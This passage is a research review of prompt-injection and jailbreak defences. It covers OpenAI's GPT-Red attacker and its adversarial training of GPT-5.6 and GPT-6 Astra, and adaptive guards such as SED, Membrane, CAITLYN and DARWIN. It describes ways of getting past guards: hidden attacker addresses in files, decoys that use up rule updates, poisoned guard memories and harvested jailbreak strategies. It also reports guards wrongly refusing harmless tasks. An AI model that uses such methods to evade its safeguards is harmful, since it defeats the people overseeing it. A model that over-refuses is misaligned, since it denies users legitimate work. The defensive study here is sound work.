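GPT-5.6 was not among the defenders in GPT-Red's training. After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections and included them in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, alongside tasks that taught ordinary skills and other safety behaviour. GPT-Red no longer learned from the results, so this second stage is adversarial training with a fixed attacker.

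The two sides still adapt to each other from one release to the next. OpenAI had already used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train earlier production models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Each hardened model can then help train a stronger attacker for the next release. Keeping the attacker separate also means OpenAI doesn't have to release a model it deliberately taught to attack.

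The table shows how often different attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6.

| Test | Attacks | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections in held-out tasks | New attacks by GPT-Red | 0.05 |
| Rebuilt 2025 contest | New attacks by GPT-Red | below 4 |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Stored attacks from a specialised attacker | 4.1 |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and a domain | Automated attacks absent from training | 11 to just under 50 |
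| Original 2025 contest attacks | Stored attacks by people | 0 |

On the most demanding tests, 11% to just under 50% of attacks still worked. For one of these tests, the team ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For others, the team kept one dataset from each main area and every agentic coding task out of training. GPT-5.6's resistance rose on all of these tests during training, so it learned more than how to recognise particular attacks.

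These rates overstate the danger of a typical attack because the team chose attacks that had already proved strong. Some apparent failures may also come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because those attacks are static and older than GPT-5.6. (One attack initially counted as a success, but a person checked it and found a grading error.)

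Even the 0.05% for direct injections depends on the choice of attacks, because it is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in one set of tasks. Stored fake chain-of-thought attacks, which are also direct injections, succeeded about 80 times as often. They had succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1, so the improvement is still very large.

How much of that improvement came from GPT-Red is unclear, because the paper includes no version of GPT-5.6 trained without it. GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training but no attacks from a strong automated attacker, and GPT-5.6 is a newer model that differs in other ways. The announcement says that training left ordinary abilities intact and didn't make the model refuse legitimate requests by default, but it gives no figures for either claim.

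### The missing fresh attacker

Except for the human attacks, every result in the table comes from GPT-Red or related attackers. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it could have adapted to patterns specific to them. The rebuilt contest is harder than a static test because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. But GPT-Red's parameters were never updated against GPT-5.6, whereas the ninth Go attacker trained against the finished defender.

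The equivalent test would be to train a successor to GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and see how far its success rate rises. None of the results above comes from an attacker trained this way. Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's tests because the company keeps GPT-Red private.

Two features of the tests make them harder on the model than real attacks would be. GPT-Red can sometimes see everything the defender did, which an outside attacker usually can't, and the rebuilt contest leaves out the protections OpenAI adds around the model in its products. Neither feature makes up for testing with a familiar attacker, because that problem depends on which attacks GPT-Red tries.

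Results from other tests of GPT-5.6 are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on the versions used in ChatGPT, reports that the flagship version, Sol, resisted every injection in a set of known ones delivered through connected apps. GPT-5.3 Instant had already resisted 99.8% of them, so the test could show little progress. NeuralTrust, a security company, points out that in the original June results Sol resisted only 91.0% of injections delivered through function calls, which developers use to connect a model to their own tools.

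### Results for GPT-6 and Claude

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows a better comparison because it adds attacks from an outside company. OpenAI hardened GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with an extended version of the GPT-Red approach, then tested it with the GPT-Red evaluations it had used for GPT-5.6. Gray Swan, which builds security tests for AI systems, supplied 1,810 indirect injections selected from its attack arenas earlier in 2026.

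The next table combines these results with figures for GPT-5.6 Sol from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The first two rows give averages per attempt, and the last row gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Attack success (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct injections | 0.05 | 0.01 |
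| GPT-Red, indirect injections | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Gray Swan, indirect injections, 15 attempts | 27.0 | 8.5 |

Astra's failure rate was about 18 times lower than Sol's against indirect injections from GPT-Red, but only about three times lower against Gray Swan's attacks. The difference in how the two tests count failures doesn't explain this gap. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the Gray Swan results would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, still only a 3.5-fold improvement. Results against the company's own attacker therefore seem to overstate progress against other people's attacks.

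Sol's family of models had resisted every stored human attack from the 2025 contest, yet Gray Swan's newer fixed collection had a 27.0% chance of breaking Sol within 15 attempts. The two tests cover different kinds of task and count attempts differently, but the newer attacks were clearly not too easy to resist. They predate both Sol and Astra, so these rates don't show how well attackers could do by revising their attacks against Astra. According to the card, Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which may account for some of its lead over Sol.

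A smaller model may be more or less robust than the flagship of its generation. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 3.32% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, which are both cheaper and slightly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol, a companion to Astra, resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in OpenAI's tests. If both models faced the same test, attacks succeeded almost 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra, so a result for the flagship may not apply to the cheaper model a developer uses.

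Anthropic's Claude models have also become more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate seen up to then on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next version's system card, notes further improvement against indirect injections. These results can't show whether co-training works better than other methods, because the companies' models differ in many ways besides how they were trained to resist attacks.

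### Gaps that OpenAI acknowledges

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". They say GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. In its earlier post on Atlas, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

In the August update, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 resisted multi-turn jailbreaks only about as well as recent earlier models when attackers could probe the model and adapt during the conversation. OpenAI ran the test at the models' lowest reasoning setting and calls the results directional, not definitive, but there is no sign in them that training on prompt injections also protected the model against these jailbreaks.

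GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on a similar test with multi-turn attackers, in which a defender passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained with. In a separate test with fixed jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI hadn't used for training. Both tests are better evidence of general robustness than another run of GPT-Red would be. However, the multi-turn attackers came from internal red-teaming exercises, and OpenAI doesn't say in the card that any of them trained against Astra.

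The paper shows that GPT-Red can make convincing image attacks but gives no separate results for GPT-5.6's resistance to them. GPT-Red's threat model also excludes attacks like those from CoER's attacker, which can spread across several tool results and respond to the agent's actions, so a low success rate for GPT-Red is little evidence of resistance to that kind of attack.

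## New kinds of attack after deployment

After release, a defender will meet types of attack that did not exist when its developer trained it. The developer then has to teach it to resist each new type quickly, without undoing its resistance to the old ones. The process has five steps:

1. Someone begins to use a new type of attack.
2. The developer discovers it, perhaps through a harmful result, a user's report or a published paper.
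3. The developer collects examples and updates the defence.
4. The developer tests the update on old attacks and on harmless requests.
5. The updated defence reaches users.

Users remain vulnerable from the first step to the last. Suppose attackers make r attempts a day, which succeed with probability p before the update and q after it. If the update arrives after D days, the expected number of successes in the first T days is

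$$r\,\big[\,pD+q\,(T-D)\,\big]$$

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day with a new type of attack, which succeeds 60% of the time before the defender is updated (p) and 5% of the time afterward (q). If the update takes a week, 5,350 attempts succeed in the first 30 days. Delivering the same update in one day cuts that to 2,050, while keeping the week-long delay but halving q to 2.5% cuts it only to 4,775. If attackers switch to another new type every five days, a week-long update always arrives after they have switched.

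### Continual adaptive robustness

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied this problem on image classifiers. Their goal, continual adaptive robustness, sets one limit on the defender's loss in normal times and a looser one just after a new attack appears. Let K(t) be the set of attacks the developer knows about at time t. The loss of the current model h_t counts the worst known attack P on each image:

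$$\mathcal{L}(h_t,t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)}\ell\big(h_t(P(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The defence achieves the goal if, at all times,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_t,t)\le\begin{cases}\delta_{\text{unknown}}&\text{within a period }\Delta t\text{ of discovering a new attack}\\ \delta_{\text{known}}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where δ_unknown is larger than δ_known. The model therefore needs some resistance to attacks it has never trained on, and the developer has a grace period Δt to restore full protection. The clock starts when the developer discovers the attack, so any damage before then does not count.

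Dai and colleagues first train the model on one type of attack, then fine-tune it briefly whenever another appears. At both stages they add a penalty to the loss, called adversarial ℓ2 regularisation:

$$R(h)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here h(x) is the model's list of raw scores for the possible labels, m is the number of training images, and C(x) is the set of altered images the attack can make from x. The penalty is large if an attack can change the scores a lot, even when the predicted label stays the same.

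The reason for this penalty is a bound on how much more damage one attack can do than another. If the loss changes by at most M₁ for each unit of change in the scores, an attack can raise the loss above its value on the clean image by at most M₁ times the distance it moves the scores. Applying this to two attacks gives, with high probability,

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\ \le\ \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D_n$$

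where D_n allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of images n grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, a model that resists one should resist the other almost as well. But a developer can only penalise movement under attacks that already exist. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this also limits movement under a future attack, so that has to be tested.

### Old and new attacks after each update

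The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and introduced four types of attack in turn. The first limits the total change to the pixels, the second distorts the image's shape, the third limits the change to each pixel, and the fourth shifts the colours. The table gives percentage accuracy on attacked images. The last column counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack known at that stage.

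| Stage | Training | Total change | Distortion | Per-pixel change | Colour | All known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | Plain | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 69.7 |
| | With penalty | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 69.8 |
| After distortion appears | New attack only | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| | Old and new attacks | 57.9 | 54.3 | 14.4 | 51.1 | 48.1 |
| | Old and new, with penalty | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 55.8 |
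| After per-pixel change appears | New attack only | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 8.0 |
| | Old and new attacks | 67.3 | 48.1 | 33.4 | 62.5 | 29.0 |
| | Old and new, with penalty | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.7 |
| After colour shifts appear | New attack only | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |
| | Old and new attacks | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 |
| | Old and new, with penalty | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

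Fine-tuning only on the new attack made the model forget earlier ones. Its accuracy on distorted images fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after the next update and to 3.9% after the following one. Replaying old attacks during fine-tuning prevented most of this loss, and the penalty improved the result further.

The penalty helped most before any update. A model trained only against attacks that limited the total change to an image classified 48.2% of distorted images correctly with the penalty and 2.1% without it.

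That update, which trained the regularised model to resist distortion, also cut the model's accuracy under the next attack, a per-pixel attack the developer didn't yet know about, from 34.0% at release to 15.4%. Accuracy against all four attacks at once was 31.3% before any update, 15.3% after the first and 34.9% after the third, a total gain of 3.6 points.

Regularised updates took about three hours each. A slower method, which trains on the worst known attack for each image and uses no penalty, took 8.5 hours for the last update and reached 36.0%, compared with 34.9% for the regularised method. Retraining from scratch on the worst attack took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole regularised sequence, and reached 37.4%. On two other image collections, retraining from scratch gave better results than the faster fine-tuning.

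### Updating a memory instead of the model

Language models take longer to retrain than small image classifiers, and many developers build agents on models they cannot retrain. Several defences therefore leave the model's weights unchanged and instead update the text given to the model or the rules a filter applies.

Text alone can change an agent's behaviour a good deal. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a file of instructions as a guard, which the agent consults before it acts, and repeatedly edited the file using feedback from test attacks. On two families of risk excluded from this process, attack success fell from 60.6% to 11.5%. All the editing happened before the final tests, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly the file could be adapted to a new attack.

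A defence with a memory doesn't necessarily learn after release. Li, Hou and colleagues' *EvoDefense* (2026) trains a guard model on data from a library of past attempts. At deployment, the developers freeze the guard and don't use the library. The guard can still retry within a single request, but it carries nothing over to the next.

### Self-Evolving Defense

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, measured how much protection fixed guards lose when attackers adapt. They put two guards in front of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model: Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens prompts, and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a prepared memory.

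| Attack on HarmBench requests | No guard (%) | Llama Guard 3 (%) | SafeHarbor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed attacks | 25.6 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| X-Teaming | 50.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 97.9 | 93.4 |

X-Teaming revises its prompts after seeing the defended agent's replies, and the guards let through more than a third of its episodes. It is also a stronger attack than the precomputed ones, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the guards cut the precomputed attacks' success rate by more than 60% but X-Teaming's by only 20% to 30%. AutoDAN-Turbo got past both guards almost every time.

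Self-Evolving Defense (SED) updates its memory whenever an attack succeeds. After each episode, a judge reads everything the agent did. If the judge finds harm, the system stores a record of the episode and writes one or more general rules from it. Each rule specifies when it applies, what warning signs to look for and how to respond. The system arranges the rules in a tree, with general ones above specific ones, and merges duplicates. Before the next task, it selects at most three relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions, along with the general rules above them in the tree.

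On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this cut X-Teaming's success rate to 7.8% and AutoDAN-Turbo's to 17.8%. Storing the episodes without turning them into rules gave rates of 19.7% and 42.3%, so generalising from each failure matters. The advantage over a fixed guard can be much smaller on a model that is harder to break. On GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded 8.5% of the time against SED and 10.1% against SafeHarbor.

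The attackers in these tests kept adapting while the memory grew. In one run of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defence, typically in three iterations. With SED, it succeeded on 10, taking a median of 11.5 iterations. Many of these successes came early, while the memory was nearly empty.

Le and colleagues also froze the memory after 100 requests and continued the X-Teaming attacks on GLM-5.2. Over the whole run, attacks succeeded 13.4% of the time, compared with 9.4% when the memory kept growing and 23.4% with no defence. Most of the benefit therefore came from the memory built during the first 100 requests.

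Le and colleagues acknowledge that an attack very different from earlier ones may not match any stored rule. The judge can also miss a successful attack, and then the system writes no rule. In the experiments, the agent and the judge were the same model, so an attack that worked on the agent may well have gone undetected by the judge.

### Membrane

A guard that uses a memory of past attacks can wrongly block harmless requests that resemble them. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing each blocking rule with its exceptions. For example, an entry might block fictional or research framings that ask for practical details about weapons, but allow similar-sounding requests to plan safety procedures.

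Membrane learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that use the same technique. A reviewer model checks whether the guard let the harmful request through or refused the harmless one. Another model then decides whether to create, change or delete an entry, or do nothing. A simple program rejects badly formed or duplicate entries.

Choi and colleagues simulated a new attack by building the memory from five attack methods and then exposing the guard to a sixth. The guard could learn from each request only after answering it. The table shows the rates in per cent, first with a fixed memory and then for the final part of the run with a growing memory.

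| New attack | HarmBench, attack success | HarmBench, false refusals | AgentHarm, attack success | AgentHarm, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.2 → 16.4 | 5.0 → 5.1 | 42.0 → 23.2 | 4.0 → 10.7 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 46.6 → 27.0 | 2.5 → 5.4 | 73.9 → 34.5 | 5.1 → 17.0 |
| TAP | 15.9 → 8.0 | 2.8 → 4.5 | 27.8 → 14.3 | 9.1 → 15.1 |
| ReNeLLM (nested rewriting) | 13.4 → 3.2 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 31.2 → 1.8 | 7.4 → 13.0 |
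| FlipAttack (altered characters) | 15.0 → 0.7 | 5.0 → 4.8 | 33.0 → 6.5 | 8.0 → 17.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8 → 20.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 | 53.4 → 39.9 | 4.5 → 9.4 |

Attack success fell in all 12 runs, though only slightly for PAIR on HarmBench. False refusals rose in 11 of them, and on AgentHarm they roughly doubled or tripled in most cases. The second figure in each pair comes from the end of the run, so it doesn't include the harm done while the guard was still learning.

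The test was also easier than a real deployment. The guard received the harmless half of each pair, which a deployed system would have to write itself. And Choi and colleagues prepared the attacks in advance against the unguarded model, so the attacker didn't adapt as the memory improved. Their threat model excludes attackers who know both the memory and the guard's instructions.

### CAITLYN

In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a filter that inspects the outside content an agent reads, such as web pages and files. Short programs first look for known patterns, and a language model then checks whatever they let through. When the filter misses an attack, a second system tries to write a new rule.

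Once deployed, CAITLYN would look for signs of a missed attack, such as unusual tool calls, file changes or network connections, and then search for the text that caused them. Users can also submit suspicious text. In the experiments, Liang and colleagues supplied the missed attacks directly, so they tested how well CAITLYN makes repairs after a missed attack more than how well it finds one.

A language model drafts each rule from a statistical profile of the missed attacks and a few similar older ones. It doesn't see the missed text, so it is less likely to copy the wording. The system accepts a rule only if it matches every missed example and flags no more than one of five harmless samples. A later check removes rules that are too broad.

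The team tested CAITLYN on 200 new prompt injections in nine families, none of which contain obvious commands. One file, for example, lists a real security contact but gives the attacker's address in a later field. CAITLYN's original rules let 77.0% to 79.5% of the attacks succeed, depending on the agent. After one update, the success rate fell to about 39% on all three agents.

This average combines very different results. In three attack families, the success rate fell from at least 96% to 4% or less. In four others, it stayed between 83% and 100%. Attacks from the last two families had never worked on any of the agents. Half of the 200 cases had also supplied the examples for the new rules, although the rules generalised well within the three families they covered.

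In a separate test, the nine families arrived one at a time. The filter's detection rate on new cases rose from 16% to 30%, with no rise in false alarms and no loss of earlier detections. But 10 of the 14 extra detections were in a family of attacks that had never worked on the agents, so the practical gain was probably small.

Adding a rule doesn't weaken the existing ones, so CAITLYN avoids the forgetting that fine-tuning caused in Dai and colleagues' experiment. But it can still lose old defenses, because its library holds at most 256 active rules and gradually retires unused ones. An attacker who waits long enough could then reuse an old method.

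Liang and colleagues then gave an attacker the source of the new rules and five attempts to rewrite each of 113 blocked injections. In 50 cases, the rules matched the attacker's target, such as a particular address, which the rewrite had to keep. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 past the filter.

One more rule caught all 38, and the false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. This is weak evidence that the filter would stop the next attack, because the system would have rejected any rule that missed one of the 38. The attacker was never run against the repaired filter, though it had beaten the previous version in at most five attempts.

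### DARWIN: learning from outside the loop

The defences above act only once an attack reaches them. An attacker in the developer's training loop can find some weaknesses earlier, but it may only produce variations of one strategy, as all nine attackers in the Go experiment did. Outside sources can supply attack methods that the loop might never produce.

The attacker in Qi, Wu and colleagues' *DARWIN* (2026) collects jailbreak strategies from public platforms. It discards those that are too similar to existing strategies, tests the rest on a local model, and keeps those that succeed often enough. It also combines and mutates strategies, and revises those that fail. During an attack, it applies one strategy after another and learns which strategy is most likely to help after a particular one fails.

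The guard, a separate model that screens prompts, trains on these attacks as they appear. It also trains on harmless requests disguised with the same strategies, so that it learns to judge the request itself instead of its disguise. On one test of over-refusal, the finished guard allowed 80% of the harmless prompts. A guard trained without the disguised harmless requests allowed 59%, and one trained without any harmless requests allowed 25%.

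Outside strategies made the attacker much stronger. The full version succeeded on 78.2% of HarmBench requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to 60 queries per request. A version that started with the same 50 strategies but could not collect more from outside succeeded on 52.0%. Collecting strategies is not enough by itself, since an attacker that picked at random from 200 collected strategies succeeded on only 25.2%.

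Qi and colleagues also ran DARWIN's attacker against the published co-trained defenders from *MAGIC* and the lifelong safety alignment experiment, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time against every one. Training against an attacker that kept learning had not prepared them for a later one that had a wider range of strategies and could combine them after each failure.

DARWIN's own guard improved against attack families held out of training. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% when the attacker had 50 strategies to 26% when it had 200. The final rate was 49% with a strategy pool that never grew and 38% with one that grew without using the current guard's responses.

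Across nine collections of harmful prompts, the guard caught 95.0% on average. A guard trained on new attacks from a frozen attacker with all 200 strategies caught 92.5%, and one trained on a fixed set of that attacker's prompts caught 89.6%. An attacker with varied strategies therefore provides most of the benefit on these tests, even if it stops learning. No comparison removed only the outside sources, so it is unclear how much those sources helped the guard as opposed to the attacker.

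Outside sources also contain only what someone has made public, so they may help a developer learn sooner about a published jailbreak, but not about one that its inventor keeps secret.

### Poisoned updates

Attackers can change a defence that learns from its inputs. Choi and colleagues tested this on Membrane by adding false entries equal to 10% or 20% of its memory. Some were written to make the guard allow harmful requests, and others to make it block harmless ones.

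False permissions had almost no effect, probably because the guard treats entries as background information and not as orders. Attack success never rose above 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for a clean memory. False prohibitions did more damage, raising false refusals from 10.8% to 32.1% when an attacker could write entries directly into the memory. An attacker could use this to stop a service from answering questions on a chosen topic.

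Giving unreviewed entries a tenth of the normal weight brought false refusals back to 10.8%. But an entry about a real new attack also starts out unreviewed, so the lower weight would delay protection against that attack until someone approved the entry.

CAITLYN can share attack samples and rules between users, so a poisoned rule would spread as easily as a good one. The feature is off by default, and human experts must approve each contribution. Liang and colleagues describe these safeguards but did not test them against attacks.

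Limits on updating create another opening. By default, CAITLYN waits an hour between attempts to write rules and makes at most ten attempts a day. These limits stop a flood of attacks from running up large bills, but an attacker might use up the day's attempts with decoys before sending the real attack.

### False alarms and repeated patches

A small rise in false alarms matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may read dozens of web pages and files during one task. If each of 20 harmless items has an independent 0.4% chance of setting off the filter, about 8% of tasks trigger a false alarm. At 2.0%, about 33% do. CAITLYN's false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0% after one repair, and several more repairs like that could make the filter unusable.

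CAITLYN's first check on new rules is also weak. A rule that wrongly flags 10% of harmless text has a 92% chance of flagging no more than one of five samples, so the later check for broad rules has to catch most such rules. Of the 24 rules the system accepted while learning the nine families, only four passed that later check.

SED has a related problem with legitimate tasks that include a step that looks harmful out of context, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. When the judge misclassifies such a task as a successful attack, the system writes a rule that blocks similar work. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, the agent scored 66.9% with no memory, 64.7% with a frozen set of rules learned from attacks, and 63.1% when the memory kept learning from the harmless tasks.

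Each patch also gives attackers something new to study. If they can query the updated defence or read its rules, they can start searching again at once, while the developer has to wait for another failure. Fast updates help only if each one blocks many rewrites, or if finding the next successful rewrite takes the attacker more effort than the repair takes the developer. CAITLYN's test gives little reason to expect the first, since the attacker got past the defence with 60% of the blocked injections it was able to rewrite.

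### How long the experiments ran

These studies ran few rounds, and most did not give an attacker a full chance to respond to the last update.

| Study | Updates | Attacks on the updated defence |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Three, in each of two orders of attack | New attacks, computed against each model, of the same four types |
| SED | One pass through each set of requests, learning from each failure the judge found | Adaptive attacks during the pass, and on a memory frozen after 100 requests |
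| Membrane | One pass of 640 requests on HarmBench and 352 on AgentHarm | Prepared attacks only |
| CAITLYN | One update for the agents, nine stages in the separate stream, and one repair | Rewrites before the repair, none after it |
| DARWIN | Six expansions of the attacker's pool, from 50 to 200 strategies | Attack families kept out of training |

None of the studies measured attacks over calendar time. Dai and colleagues treat time as a sequence of steps, and the only real durations they give are training hours. The other teams fed attacks to the defence one after another, with no gap between an attack's first use and its discovery.

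CAITLYN's default settings suggest the real delays could be long. Depending on the settings, a rule based on actual examples can take effect as soon as the system accepts it. A rule based only on suspicious behaviour first goes through a trial, which can last seven days, and blocks nothing during that time. CAITLYN needed 77 attempts at writing rules to learn the nine families, which would take at least eight days at ten attempts a day.

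OpenAI's successive production models cover a longer period, but the published results describe each model at a single point in time and don't include how many attacks succeeded between updates. For all of these defences, the delay D in the formula above is still unmeasured against live attackers.
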